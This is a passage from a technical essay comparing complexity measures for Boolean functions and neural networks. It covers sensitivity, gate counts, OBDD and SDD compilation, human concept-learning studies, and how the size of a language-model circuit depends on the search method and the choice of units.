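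The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. Suppose the neuron's two weights have sizes 2 and 1. If both are positive, the neuron outputs 1 in three of the four rows. With weights 2 and −1 it outputs 1 in two rows, with −2 and 1 in one row, and with both negative in none. Each choice of signs is equally likely and gives a different t, so the four values of t are equally likely. Mingard and colleagues show that the same is true for any number of inputs and almost any set of weight sizes. Adding hidden layers makes unbalanced truth tables even more common.

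With seven inputs, t is almost always between 47 and 81 for a function drawn uniformly at random, but it is spread evenly from 0 to 127 for the random neuron.

A very small or very large t forces a function to be simple. Writing out its t true rows as a sum of products takes t(n − 1) ANDs and t − 1 ORs. One can instead write out the rows where the function is 0 and negate the result. The shortest expression therefore never has more than

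n · min(t, 2ⁿ − t) − 1

operations, as Mingard and colleagues prove. For seven inputs, t is at most 9 or at least 119 in 15% of random neurons, and all of these neurons compute functions that need at most 62 operations. In the middle of the range the bound tells us little. A single variable and four-input parity both have t = 8, which gives a bound of 31, but they need 0 and 15 operations.

The same number also drives sensitivity. Suppose someone places t ones at random in a column of N = 2ⁿ rows, with no pattern whatsoever. The expected sensitivity is

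2t(N − t) / (N(N − 1))

| t, out of 128 rows | Entropy | Expected sensitivity with random placement | Upper limit on SOP literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 28 |
| 16 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 112 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.50 | 448 |

A table for seven inputs has 448 pairs of neighbours, so the sensitivity of a randomly filled column is usually within a few hundredths of the expected value. If t varied across such columns as widely as it does for the random neuron, entropy and sensitivity would correlate almost perfectly, even though the columns have no structure for either to measure. The correlations that Bhattamishra and colleagues found may well reflect more than this, but we can't tell how much more from a comparison that mixes different values of t.

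### An early test on every four-input function

The same problem affects one of the first attempts to link a complexity measure to training. *A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* (Franco, 2001) proposes a measure that does not require finding an optimal circuit. Its main term is the share of pairs of neighbouring inputs with different outputs, which is sensitivity. "Implementation" in the paper's full title means training a neural network, not building a circuit.

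Franco trained a network with seven hidden neurons on each of the 65,536 functions of four inputs. He used half of the 16 rows in each function's truth table for training, a quarter to decide when to stop, and the last quarter for testing. He also recorded how many epochs (passes through the training rows) the network needed to reduce its training error to 25%.

| Sensitivity | Functions | Accuracy on test rows | Epochs to 25% training error |
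|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 96 | 0.88 | 13 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 424 | 0.83 | 42 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 8,416 | 0.65 | 67 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 13,568 | 0.55 | 88 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 34,092 | 0.46 | 114 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 8,416 | 0.41 | 137 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 424 | 0.40 | 158 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 96 | 0.35 | 195 |
| 0.9–1 | 2 | 0.50 | 208 |

Franco took this apparently strong relationship as support for the measure, but at the low end it may have little to do with sensitivity. The 96 functions between 0.1 and 0.2 are exactly those whose output is the same in every row except one row or two neighbouring rows. Always guessing the more common output would be right in 90% of their rows, while the trained network scored 88%. For the next 424 functions, both figures are about 83%. Training time has the same problem. With at most two exceptional rows, always giving the more common output makes at most two mistakes on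 the eight training rows, so a network can reach the 25% target without learning where the exceptions are.

Functions with high sensitivity give better evidence, because all 522 with sensitivity above 0.7 have between six and ten true rows, so t hardly varies. Training time still rises with sensitivity, from 158 epochs to 195, and then to 208 for parity and its negation. Sensitivity therefore seems to predict training time for this network beyond what t explains. Accuracy on the test rows falls below one half for these functions, probably because the network tends to give an unseen row the same output as its neighbours, most of which have the opposite output.

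Written size was a worse predictor in a later study with larger formulas. In *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks*, Tavares, Avelar and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise which settings of the variables satisfy a formula. Some formulas encoded whether a graph can be coloured with three colours so that connected points differ. The networks perfectly learned about 65% of these formulas for the smallest graphs, close to 90% for medium-sized graphs, and about 65% for the largest. In another test, the networks perfectly learned every formula in a set, including some with hundreds of thousands of variables. Tavares and colleagues suggest that small formulas were harder because they have fewer satisfying settings to learn from. If so, the number of true rows affected this result too, this time by limiting the training data.

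### Comparing functions with equal numbers of true rows

The solution is to compare only functions with the same number of inputs and the same t. Mingard and colleagues did this for single neurons with seven inputs. They drew 100 million sets of weights, grouped the resulting functions by t, and compared Lempel–Ziv complexity within each group. Complexity varied much more at t = 64 than at t = 9. In the groups with larger t, the neurons computed simple functions more often than complex ones.

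This preference cannot come from t. With five inputs, a neuron with uniformly distributed weights computed a given single-variable function about three times as often as the average function with the same t. With normally distributed weights, the ratio was about ten, even though both distributions give the same probabilities for t.

Doing the same for gate counts requires knowing the smallest circuit for each function. An essay by Chernowitz (2026), in *Leveraged Learning*, includes the minimum gate counts for all 65,536 functions of four inputs, counting AND gates in an and-inverter graph. It uses these counts to measure simplicity for an idealised learner that expects simple explanations. Most of the counts come from exact synthesis that others had published. Chernowitz recomputed ten of them, chosen at random, and found no discrepancies. More than half of the functions need seven or eight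 gates, and only 320 need ten, the maximum.

Chernowitz compares these gate counts with statistics read from a truth table: how many inputs matter, whether both outputs occur, and how far the 1s outnumber the 0s. Four-input functions have 28 combinations of these statistics. Adding the gate count raises this to 102, so each combination of statistics includes three or four different gate counts on average. Even with two inputs, a single variable and XOR both output 1 in two of the four rows, but the variable needs no gates and XOR needs three.

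The measures disagree more on four-input functions when t is fixed at 8. The negation of parity is 1 when an even number of inputs are 1. One function in the table below is the same except that its outputs in rows 0000 and 1110 are flipped.

| Function with t = 8 | SOP literals | Lempel–Ziv phrases | Sensitivity | AND gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (a + b) XOR c XOR d | 20 | 6 | 0.75 | at most 7 |
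| Negated parity, two rows changed | 24 | 5 | 0.75 | 10 |
| Parity | 32 | 7 | 1 | 9 |

Parity is the most complex of the four functions by SOP size, Lempel–Ziv count and sensitivity, but another function needs more gates. Changing two rows of negated parity lowers all three of those measures but raises the gate count from nine to ten, because the changes break the regularity that lets a circuit build parity from identical blocks. The two functions in the middle of the table have the same number of inputs and true rows and the same sensitivity, but one needs at least three more gates.

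A handful of chosen examples cannot establish how often such disagreements occur. The full set of four-input functions is small enough to settle this, and a fair study of it would have to take several precautions:

- Group the functions by t and by the number of inputs that matter, and compute the correlations within each group.
- Count functions as one if they differ only in the names or negations of their inputs, or in a negated output. These changes affect neither the number of AND gates nor sensitivity. They reduce the 65,536 functions to 222 classes, so treating every function as a separate piece of evidence would make the results look far more certain than they are.
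- Average the Lempel–Ziv count over all orders of the inputs, and compute SOP size for both the function and its negation.
- Shuffle the outputs within each truth table and repeat the calculation. Any correlation between the measures that remains is due to t.

The answer would still apply only to functions drawn with equal probability from the whole set. Training produces some functions more often than others, so a claim about learned circuits would require repeating the analysis with each function weighted by how often training produces it. For larger networks, the comparison would have to use gate counts from a synthesis program instead of exact minimum gate counts.

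### Measuring the weights instead of the function

A more recent line of work computes complexity from a network's weights. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, trained small networks with binary weights to recognise handwritten digits. At each training step they cut the weight matrices into blocks of four by four bits and computed two measures. The first was entropy, but of a different kind from the entropy of a truth table: it measures how evenly the various blocks occur. The second, the *block decomposition method*, estimates the length of the shortest program that could produce the weights:

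BDM = sum over distinct blocks of (K + log₂ m)

Here K is the estimated length of the shortest program that prints a block, and m is the number of times the block occurs. A block with a simple pattern has a low K, and repeating a block adds very little.

BDM correlated more strongly with training error than entropy did. In a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, the correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for BDM and 0.69 to 0.74 for entropy. The gap narrowed in larger networks. As a control, Sakabe and colleagues trained the same network on random inputs with random labels. Entropy then did slightly better, at 0.76 to 0.80, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for BDM. They concluded that BDM detects structure that the network has learned from real data.

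The control is a good one, but it also shows how easily high correlations arise in such experiments. Training error and both complexity measures fall over time, so the three will correlate even when the data contain nothing to learn except the individual examples. BDM and block entropy are also closer to syntactic size than to any property of the network's function, so the results do not show how complex that function is. Reordering the hidden neurons, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged but alters which weights share a block, so it can change both measures.

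### Cheap to build and hard to learn

Even an exact gate count would not predict how hard a function is to learn. A clear example is *sparse parity*, the parity of k inputs out of n. A network must learn which k inputs matter, but the smallest AND/OR circuit has 3(k − 1) gates regardless of n because it ignores the other inputs.

Learning the parity through training is much harder. Any function of only some of the k relevant inputs agrees with the parity in exactly half of the rows, so a network that has found three out of four relevant inputs still does no better than chance and gets almost no signal that it is close. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite a known result that the number of steps gradient-based methods need grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to k.

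In their experiments, transformers learned parity of four inputs out of 40 but not parity of five inputs out of 100. There are 91,390 possible sets of relevant inputs for the first function and about 75 million for the second, and their circuits need nine and 12 gates, respectively. Sensitivity puts the two functions in the wrong order, because it is the number of relevant inputs divided by the total number of inputs, which is 0.1 for the learned function and 0.05 for the other.

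Sensitivity can match the gate count even less closely. A typical function of 40 inputs has a sensitivity of about 0.5 and needs roughly 27 billion gates, by Shannon's estimate of 2ⁿ/n, while parity of all 40 inputs has a sensitivity of 1 and needs 117 gates.

How hard a function is to learn also depends on the network's initial weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 rows of seven-input functions and tested them on the rest. Networks with small initial weights made few errors on functions with low Lempel–Ziv complexity and many on complex ones. Networks with initial weights eight times as large made considerably more errors on the simple functions, because they tended to settle on functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex functions. Lempel–Ziv complexity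 therefore predicted errors much better for small initial weights than for large ones, with the same functions and architecture.

The order of difficulty can reverse between architectures. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 examples each of two functions, parity of all 40 inputs and parity of four inputs out of 40. LSTMs easily learned full parity but scored close to chance on new examples of four-input parity, while transformers learned four-input parity and struggled with full parity. An LSTM reads the inputs in sequence, so it can compute full parity by storing one bit and flipping it at every 1. With five inputs, about one in 30,000 LSTMs with random weights computed parity, compared with one in 4.3 billion functions drawn uniformly. None of 10 million transformers with random weights did.

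LSTMs also had trouble with functions that need no gates. When the correct output was a copy of one input and some of the training labels were wrong, LSTMs learned the function for shorter inputs, but with several hundred inputs their accuracy on new examples fell below 75%. Transformers remained almost perfect with several hundred inputs.

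## Is a smaller representation easier to analyse?

A smaller representation is often easier to analyse than a larger one of the same kind. For example, an algorithm that counts the inputs for which an OBDD outputs 1 visits each node once, so it takes about half as long on an OBDD with half as many nodes. But when two representations are of different kinds, the smaller is often harder to analyse. A circuit of ANDs and ORs can be exponentially smaller than any OBDD for the same function, but nobody knows a fast way to count the inputs for which an arbitrary circuit outputs 1.

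Researchers in *knowledge compilation* study this trade-off. They translate a function once, possibly using a lot of computation, into a form that allows fast answers to many later questions. Their results apply to algorithms. The evidence for human readers comes mostly from psychology experiments and is much less clear-cut.

### Which questions have fast answers

Four common questions about a circuit are whether any input makes the output 1, how many inputs do, whether two circuits compute the same function, and whether given values for some of the input variables guarantee an output of 1 whatever the others are. An algorithm for the last question can also explain a single decision. It starts with the values of all the input variables, tries dropping each in turn, and leaves it out if the rest still guarantee the output. The remaining values are enough to guarantee the output, but would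 not be if any one of them were dropped.

In *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011, first published in 2002), Darwiche and Marquis worked out which of these questions have fast algorithms for each of more than a dozen forms. Two properties matter most. A circuit is *decomposable* if the signals entering each AND depend on separate sets of inputs. It is *deterministic* if no two signals entering the same OR are ever 1 at the same time. Both definitions assume that negations occur only on the inputs. This is a mild restriction, because rewriting a circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs this way at most doubles its size.

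In the table, "yes" means that some algorithm can answer the question in time polynomial in the size of the form. "No" means that no algorithm can unless P = NP, which would also give fast algorithms for the NP-hard problems in earlier sections.

| Form | Can the output be 1? | How many inputs make it 1? | Do these settings fix it at 1? | Are two of them equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General circuit | No | No | No | No |
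| Sum of products | Yes | No | No | No |
| List of all prime implicants | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decomposable circuit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Decomposable deterministic circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| OBDD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| List of all rows with output 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The running example f = (a + b)(c + d) shows how the two properties help. Its AND is decomposable, because one bracket uses a and b and the other uses c and d. The number of ways to satisfy both brackets is therefore the product of the numbers for each. But the ORs are not deterministic, since a and b can both be 1, and simply adding their counts would include that case twice. Writing the function as

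f = (a + a′b)(c + c′d)

removes the overlap. With a = 1, b is free, which gives two settings, and a′b gives one more. Each bracket has three settings and the whole has nine. This form has six literals instead of four, and the extra two make the counting mechanical. For the 20-input function with ten such brackets, 30 literals are enough to find the count of 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

The table entry is "unknown" because Darwiche and Marquis knew of no fast algorithm that always decides correctly whether two decomposable deterministic circuits are equivalent. A fast randomised test exists, but it can give a wrong answer.

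Counting is the hardest of the four questions. *Trading inference effort versus size in CNF Knowledge Compilation* (2013) adds two more families of forms, built from ANDs of ORs, to the table. They too have fast algorithms for the other three questions but not for counting.

### When a longer expression answers faster

A sum of products gets a "no" for sufficient settings because a minimum sum of products can leave out some of a function's prime implicants. The sum of products for f lists all the sufficient settings only because it happens to contain every prime implicant of f.

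The function of three inputs that is 1 unless all three are equal has ab′ + bc′ + a′c as one of its minimum forms. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 fixes the output at 1, but no single product shows this, because bc′ is 1 only if c is 0 and a′c is 1 only if c is 1. With many inputs, a large number of products may jointly cover the remaining cases, and checking that they cover every case is a hard problem.

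The full list of six prime implicants includes a′b, so a lookup answers the question. Settings are sufficient exactly when they contain every literal of at least one prime implicant. Minimising the expression reduces the 12 literals in the full list to six, but loses useful information. Keeping the full list can take a lot of space, because a function with a short sum of products may have exponentially many prime implicants.

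In a sum of products, it is also easier to check whether given input settings fix the output at 0 than at 1, because the settings only have to contradict every product.

### What the fast answers cost in size

Darwiche and Marquis rank the forms by *succinctness*. One form is at least as succinct as another if translating a function from the second form into the first never increases its size more than polynomially. General circuits are the most succinct, followed by decomposable circuits, decomposable deterministic circuits, OBDDs and lists of true rows. Translating a function one step down this ranking can increase its size more than polynomially, although the proofs for the first two steps rely on a widely believed assumption in complexity theory. The table shows no fast answers for general circuits and four for lists of true rows.

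A larger form is not always easier to analyse. A sum of products is a special case of a decomposable circuit and can be exponentially larger than other decomposable circuits for the same function, as it is for the 20-input function. Yet it doesn't make any more of the questions easy to answer. Determinism without decomposability doesn't help with any of them.

Some functions involve no trade-off between size and ease of analysis. The OBDD for parity of eight inputs has only 15 test nodes, one for the first input and two for each of the others, because all that matters about the inputs tested so far is whether they contain an even or odd number of 1s. Parity has high sensitivity and a very large sum of products, but it is one of the easiest functions to analyse with an algorithm that works on OBDDs.

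"Fast" is also measured relative to the size of the form. An algorithm can answer almost any question about a list of true rows by reading through it, but for a function of 256 pixels the list may be too long to store. Darwiche and Marquis recommend deciding which questions to answer, then choosing the most succinct form that answers them in polynomial time. This is sensible, but compiling the function into that form also takes computation, which is worthwhile when many questions follow and may not be when there is only one.

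### Why the order of variables matters

A poor choice of variable order can make an OBDD exponentially larger. For f, a poor order adds only two nodes to the best diagram's four, but the difference grows quickly with the number of inputs. Consider again the 20-input function

(x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄) ⋯ (x₁₉ + x₂₀)

Testing the inputs in numerical order takes 20 nodes. If x₁ is 1, the first bracket is satisfied and the diagram goes straight to x₃. If x₁ is 0, the diagram tests x₂ and continues to x₃ only if x₂ is 1. At each new bracket, all paths still open lead to the same node, because the brackets already tested have no further effect.

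Now suppose the diagram tests x₁, x₃, x₅ and so on up to x₁₉ before the even-numbered inputs. After the first ten tests, the output depends on which brackets still need their second input to be 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible subsets of these brackets, and each leaves a different function of the remaining inputs, so no two can share a node. The diagram has 2,046 test nodes in total, or 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2 for n inputs.

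The function has 20 literals and 19 two-input gates in either case, so its gate count does not distinguish the two. Some functions, including some with short sums of products, have no good order.

Choosing the best order separately for each diagram also has a drawback. If two OBDDs use the same order, an algorithm can quickly combine them with an AND or an OR, or check whether one function implies the other. Both tasks are hard in general when the orders differ, although checking equivalence stays fast. Two diagrams that are each as small as possible may therefore be harder to use together than two larger ones that share an order.

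### Compiling a neuron

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, by Shi, Shih, Darwiche and Choi, gives two limits on the size of an OBDD for a threshold neuron. Finding the OBDD is NP-hard in general, so neither limit makes it easy to find for every neuron.

For a neuron with n inputs and arbitrary weights, the diagram needs on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. The inputs tested so far affect the rest of the calculation only through their weighted sum, and after i tests there are at most 2ⁱ different sums, one for each setting of those inputs. The untested inputs set a second limit. If their 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ settings are listed in order of weighted sum, the remaining threshold can divide the list in only 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ + 1 places, and each division corresponds to one function. The first limit is small near the top of the diagram and the second is small near the bottom, and they are about equal halfway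 down, at roughly 2^(n/2).

This is far smaller than a truth table with 2ⁿ rows, but for 256 inputs it still allows about 10³⁸ nodes. The other limit can be far lower. If the weights and the threshold are integers whose absolute values sum to W, the running sum can take at most about 2W relevant values at each level, so the diagram needs on the order of nW nodes. This holds for every order of the inputs, so the explosion in size described above can't occur for a neuron with small integer weights.

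A neuron that computes the majority of five inputs has five weights of 1 and a threshold of 3, so W is 8 and nW is 40. The actual diagram is smaller still, with nine test nodes. Each node corresponds to a number of 1s and a number of 0s seen so far, and neither can exceed two, because the third 1 or the third 0 decides the output. The nodes fit in a square:

| | No 1s so far | One 1 | Two 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
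| No 0s so far | 16 | 11 | 7 |
| One 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Two 0s | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The diagram starts at the top left. A 1 moves the path one cell right, and a 0 moves it one cell down. The output is 1 if the path leaves the square on the right and 0 if it leaves at the bottom.

The number in each cell is the number of ways to set the untested inputs so that the output is 1. An algorithm fills in these numbers from the bottom right, adding the numbers in the two cells that can come next. At the cell with two 1s and no 0s, for example, three inputs are untested. If the next input is 1, all four settings of the other two give output 1, and if it is 0, three of them do, which is the number in the cell below, so the total is seven. After nine additions, the top left cell holds the count for the whole function, 16 of the 32 input settings.

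For majority of 11 inputs the same construction gives 36 nodes, compared with 2,772 literals in the smallest sum of products.

W depends on how the weights are written. Shi and colleagues give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. Multiplying by 100 turns the weights and threshold into integers and gives a W of 367. But testing whether A + B − C is at least 1 computes the same function, with a W of 4. The smallest OBDD for a given variable order is the same for both versions.

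In practice, the precision of the weights greatly affected how hard a neuron was to analyse. Shi and colleagues trained single neurons with 256 inputs to tell handwritten zeros from ones and rounded the weights to different numbers of digits. Averaged over ten neurons, accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit and 98.6% with two. The size of the OBDDs grew exponentially with the number of digits, and with five digits all ten compilations ran out of memory. All the neurons had the same number of inputs and weights, so neither number could have been used to predict which ones an algorithm could analyse. Rounding slightly changes the function, so any result applies to the rounded neuron.

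### Compiling whole networks

Replacing each neuron in a network with its OBDD gives a circuit for the network, but the whole circuit need not have any of the useful properties. Shi and colleagues therefore compile it again into a *sentential decision diagram* (SDD), a generalisation of the OBDD that can branch on a whole expression instead of a single variable and can be exponentially smaller. The compiler works from the inputs towards the output, combining the SDDs that feed each gate. Combining two SDDs takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, but a long sequence of combinations can still take exponential time.

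They tested this method on small convolutional networks that classified black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. One network distinguished zeros from ones with 98.74% accuracy, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. For one image of a zero, the shortest set of sufficient settings was three white pixels. With those three fixed, the network would output "zero" whatever the other 253 pixels were. The researchers filled in the others so that the image looked like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero. They could easily make such images for other pairs of digits too.

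The SDD also showed that a group of pixels near the middle of the image never affected the output. Only one of the network's internal filters used them, and the output neuron did not depend on that filter. Determining whether an input affects the output is NP-hard for a general circuit but takes linear time for an SDD.

In another experiment they trained two networks to distinguish ones from twos, with the same architecture and different random starting weights:

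| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| SDD edges | 3,653 | 440 |
| Average pixel flips needed to change the output, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| The same for test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Most flips needed for any image | 27 | 13 |

For a single image, an algorithm can find the required number of flips in one pass through an OBDD. To find the average over all 2²⁵⁶ images, the method counts the images with output 1, then those that keep output 1 after any single flip, then those that keep it after any two, and so on. For example, the majority of five bits is 1 for 16 inputs. Six of these keep output 1 after any single flip, and one keeps it after any two. The total is 16 + 6 + 1 = 23 flips, so the average for inputs with output 1 is 23/16, or about 1.4.

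The two networks have the same number of neurons and weights, but one SDD has eight times as many edges as the other. The smaller diagram is easier to analyse, and the analysis shows that its network is easier to fool. Two networks are too few to suggest a general link between compactness and fragility. The averages over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images also exaggerate the practical difference, since almost all of those images look like random noise. On real test images the gap was narrower but in the same direction.

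### Do people find shorter formulas easier?

Darwiche and Marquis doubt that their most powerful forms suit human readers. A person will learn very little from looking directly at an SDD with 28,735 edges. A natural guess is that people find short expressions easier to analyse, and psychologists have tested a version of this idea.

In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied concepts defined by three yes-or-no features, with four examples and four non-examples each. There are six types of such concept if those that differ only by renaming or negating features are counted as the same. Participants found type I the easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which were roughly equally difficult, and type VI the hardest.

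In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman proposed that a concept's difficulty is proportional to the number of literals in its minimum factored form, the shortest expression of it using ANDs, ORs and NOTs. He tested 41 types of concept, with three or four features and two to four examples, on 215 participants in six groups, each of which saw a different family of concepts. Participants saw drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. All the examples of a "species" appeared in the upper half of the screen and all the non-examples in the lower half, for five seconds per member of the smaller set. Participants then saw each amoeba again, in random order, and judged whether it belonged to the species.

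Accuracy fell as formula length rose. People also did better when the smaller group carried the label "examples", although a function and its negation have the same factored size. Together, formula length and labelling explained about half of the variance. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013), attribute almost 20% of the variance to labelling alone, which leaves roughly 30% for formula length. Within single families, R² for the fit to length ranged from 0.37 to 0.98, but some families contained only three types of concept, so the highest values are weak evidence.

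### The trouble with Feldman's formulas

Feldman acknowledged that he had shortened his formulas with heuristics such as factoring. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, used a procedure based on Quine–McCluskey and found shorter expressions for some of Shepard's types. In *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* (2009), Vigo reported that nine of the 41 values were not minimal.

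For Type III, for example, Feldman's expression, a′(bc)′ + ab′c, has six literals, but the equivalent a′c′ + b′c has four. The table lists the counts for all six types, and its last column gives the minimum when XOR is also allowed.

| Type | Shortest expression without XOR | Feldman's count | Minimum | Minimum with XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | a′ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | ab + a′b′ | 4 | 4 | 2 |
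| III | a′c′ + b′c | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | a′b′ + c′(a′ + b′) | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | a′(b′ + c′) + abc | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | a(b′c + bc′) + a′(b′c′ + bc) | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Feldman's counts match the order of difficulty perfectly. The true minima do not match it, because type III ties with type II, which people found easier, and types III, IV and V no longer tie with each other. Allowing XOR makes the match much worse. Type VI is the negation of three-input parity, so its formula becomes shorter than those for types III and IV, although people found type VI the hardest.

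Goodwin and Johnson-Laird see no good reason to leave XOR out. One possible reason is that XOR doesn't come naturally to people, so a gate library for human readers shouldn't contain it. One of their own examples suggests this may be true. Given the description "It's red and it's square, or else it's red", most participants listed a red square as an instance. But "or else" is exclusive, and a red square makes both halves true, so only red things that are not square fit the description. The choice of library needs support from evidence of this kind, because a better fit without XOR doesn't justify leaving it out.

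Other measures do about as well as Feldman's or slightly better. Vigo's measure combines the number of examples with how often an example remains an example when one of its features changes, which is closely related to sensitivity. It explains about 42% of the variance in Feldman's data, and a later measure of Feldman's explains about 50%. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird's preferred theory explains 57%. It assumes people represent a concept as a list of cases, after merging cases in which some feature makes no difference. The cases they give for Shepard's six types never overlap, so counting them amounts to counting the products in a deterministic sum of products. If their theory is right, a flat list of separate cases suits human learners better than the shortest nested expression. However, the theory's lead over its rivals is modest and comes from a review by two of its proponents.

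### Reading is different from learning

All of these experiments measured how well people learned a concept from examples. Someone who inspects a learned circuit already has the expression and must work out what it does, so the results apply only loosely to that task.

People seldom look for the shortest Boolean expression when they describe concepts themselves. In another experiment, which Goodwin and Johnson-Laird review, participants learned which positions of three switches turned on a light. Only 2% of their descriptions were minimal. Many went beyond AND, OR and NOT, describing whether two switches were in the same position or how many pointed to the right. Every theory predicted that one concept would be difficult, but it was easy for people who noticed that the light came on when the switches were "all on or all off".

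Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested more directly how well people understand logical expressions. They took logical explanations for the decisions of software agents in highway driving, emergency triage and the hand game chopsticks, and translated them into forms from Darwiche and Marquis's classification. Formula size significantly affected comprehension, as did the subject matter and the presence of negated connectives, as in "not (a and b)". The formal properties that researchers usually associate with interpretability predicted comprehension poorly. A property such as determinism can thus make an expression much easier for an algorithm to analyse without making it much easier for a person to understand.

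### Choosing a measure for the analyst

For an algorithm that counts solutions, the relevant size is that of the smallest decomposable deterministic circuit, SDD or OBDD the compiler can produce, and compilation time should be reported with it. Gate count is a poor substitute because the same 19-gate circuit can compile to an OBDD with 20 nodes or one with 2,046.

A verifier often has a single yes-or-no question, such as whether changing up to three pixels of a given image can alter the output. It is then usually better to give the original circuit to a SAT solver than to compile it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that solver-based methods are inherently more scalable than their own, which they recommend for questions that involve counting. Gate count is more useful here because the solver's formula grows in proportion to it. However, formulas of equal size can take very different amounts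 of time to solve, so solving time is a better measure of how hard a circuit is to analyse. If the verifier has to compare many circuits with one another, it may be worth compiling them all to OBDDs with the same variable order, and the relevant size is then the number of nodes.

No size measure has comparable support for human readers. Total length is a reasonable first guess if the expression uses operations the reader knows and avoids negating whole groups. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) consider readability subjective and domain-specific, and leave it out of their formal criteria for a valid interpretation. For the majority function on 11 inputs, a reader would probably prefer the phrase "at least six of the eleven" to the sum of products, the circuit built from adders or the OBDD.

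## What is counted when a language-model circuit is called small?

The size of a language-model circuit is the number of nodes or edges left after a search has removed as much of the model as possible without losing the behaviour under study. This number depends on which parts of the model count as units, how the experiment removes them, how much change in the behaviour it tolerates and how thorough the search is. For one behaviour of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, counts range from 3 to 61 heads.

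### From a model to a circuit

That behaviour is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Senthil Kumar treats each attention head and each MLP as a node. Every node adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which nodes in later parts of the model read. Each node therefore has a possible edge to every later one.

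To test a candidate circuit, the experiment runs the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted prompt with a different correct answer, such as the same sentence with Mary giving the drink. Each edge has a gate z, which is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. The input to a node is then

sum over earlier nodes of [z · a + (1 − z) · ã]

where a is an earlier node's output on the original prompt and ã is its output on the corrupted one. Edges in the circuit carry information about the original prompt, and all other edges carry information that points to "John". If the model still prefers "Mary" about as often as it does with every gate open, the circuit is faithful. The search closes as many gates as it can, and the number still open is the circuit's size.

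GPT-2 small has 2,041 possible edges in this graph, so nobody can test every subgraph. Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe three kinds of shortcut in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. A greedy search closes one gate at a time and leaves it closed if the behaviour persists. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once and keep the edges with the highest scores. Mask-learning methods train the gates themselves while limiting how many stay open.

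The reported size of a circuit depends heavily on the quality of the search. Senthil Kumar ranked edges in several ways for four behaviours in eight models, and each time took the smallest circuit whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the full graph's. Circuits based on a simple gradient estimate had on average 2.3 times as many edges as those from a method that averages gradients over several partly corrupted states. Circuits based on a random ranking had 13 times as many. All three methods were applied to the same models, so a reported size is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit that meets the accuracy threshold, as it is for a circuit from a logic synthesis program.

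### Choosing the unit

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes how a small OpenAI model closes a string in Python code. The model has to match the quotation mark that opened the string, which may be single or double. In its first MLP layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks of either kind, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

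| Units | Size of the string-closing circuit |
|---|---|
| MLP layers and attention heads | 2 nodes |
| Neurons and attention channels | 4 nodes |
| Neurons, channels, and each read from or write to the residual stream | 12 nodes and 9 edges |

An attention channel is one of the numbers that determine which positions a head attends to or what it copies from them. Gao and colleagues use the finest units, with each edge being a single nonzero weight. Even the simplest possible MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one channel and writes to another, therefore has three nodes and two edges.

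The number of edges in a whole model depends just as strongly on such definitions. Senthil Kumar's graph for GPT-2 small gives the 12 heads in each layer a single shared input, which results in 2,041 edges. If each head had separate query, key and value inputs, as some researchers prefer, the same model would have 32,491 edges, because one edge to a layer's shared input could become as many as 36.

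### Neurons or learned features

Many researchers avoid using individual neurons as units because a model may spread one concept over many of them. Instead, they train sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether using these features makes circuits smaller.

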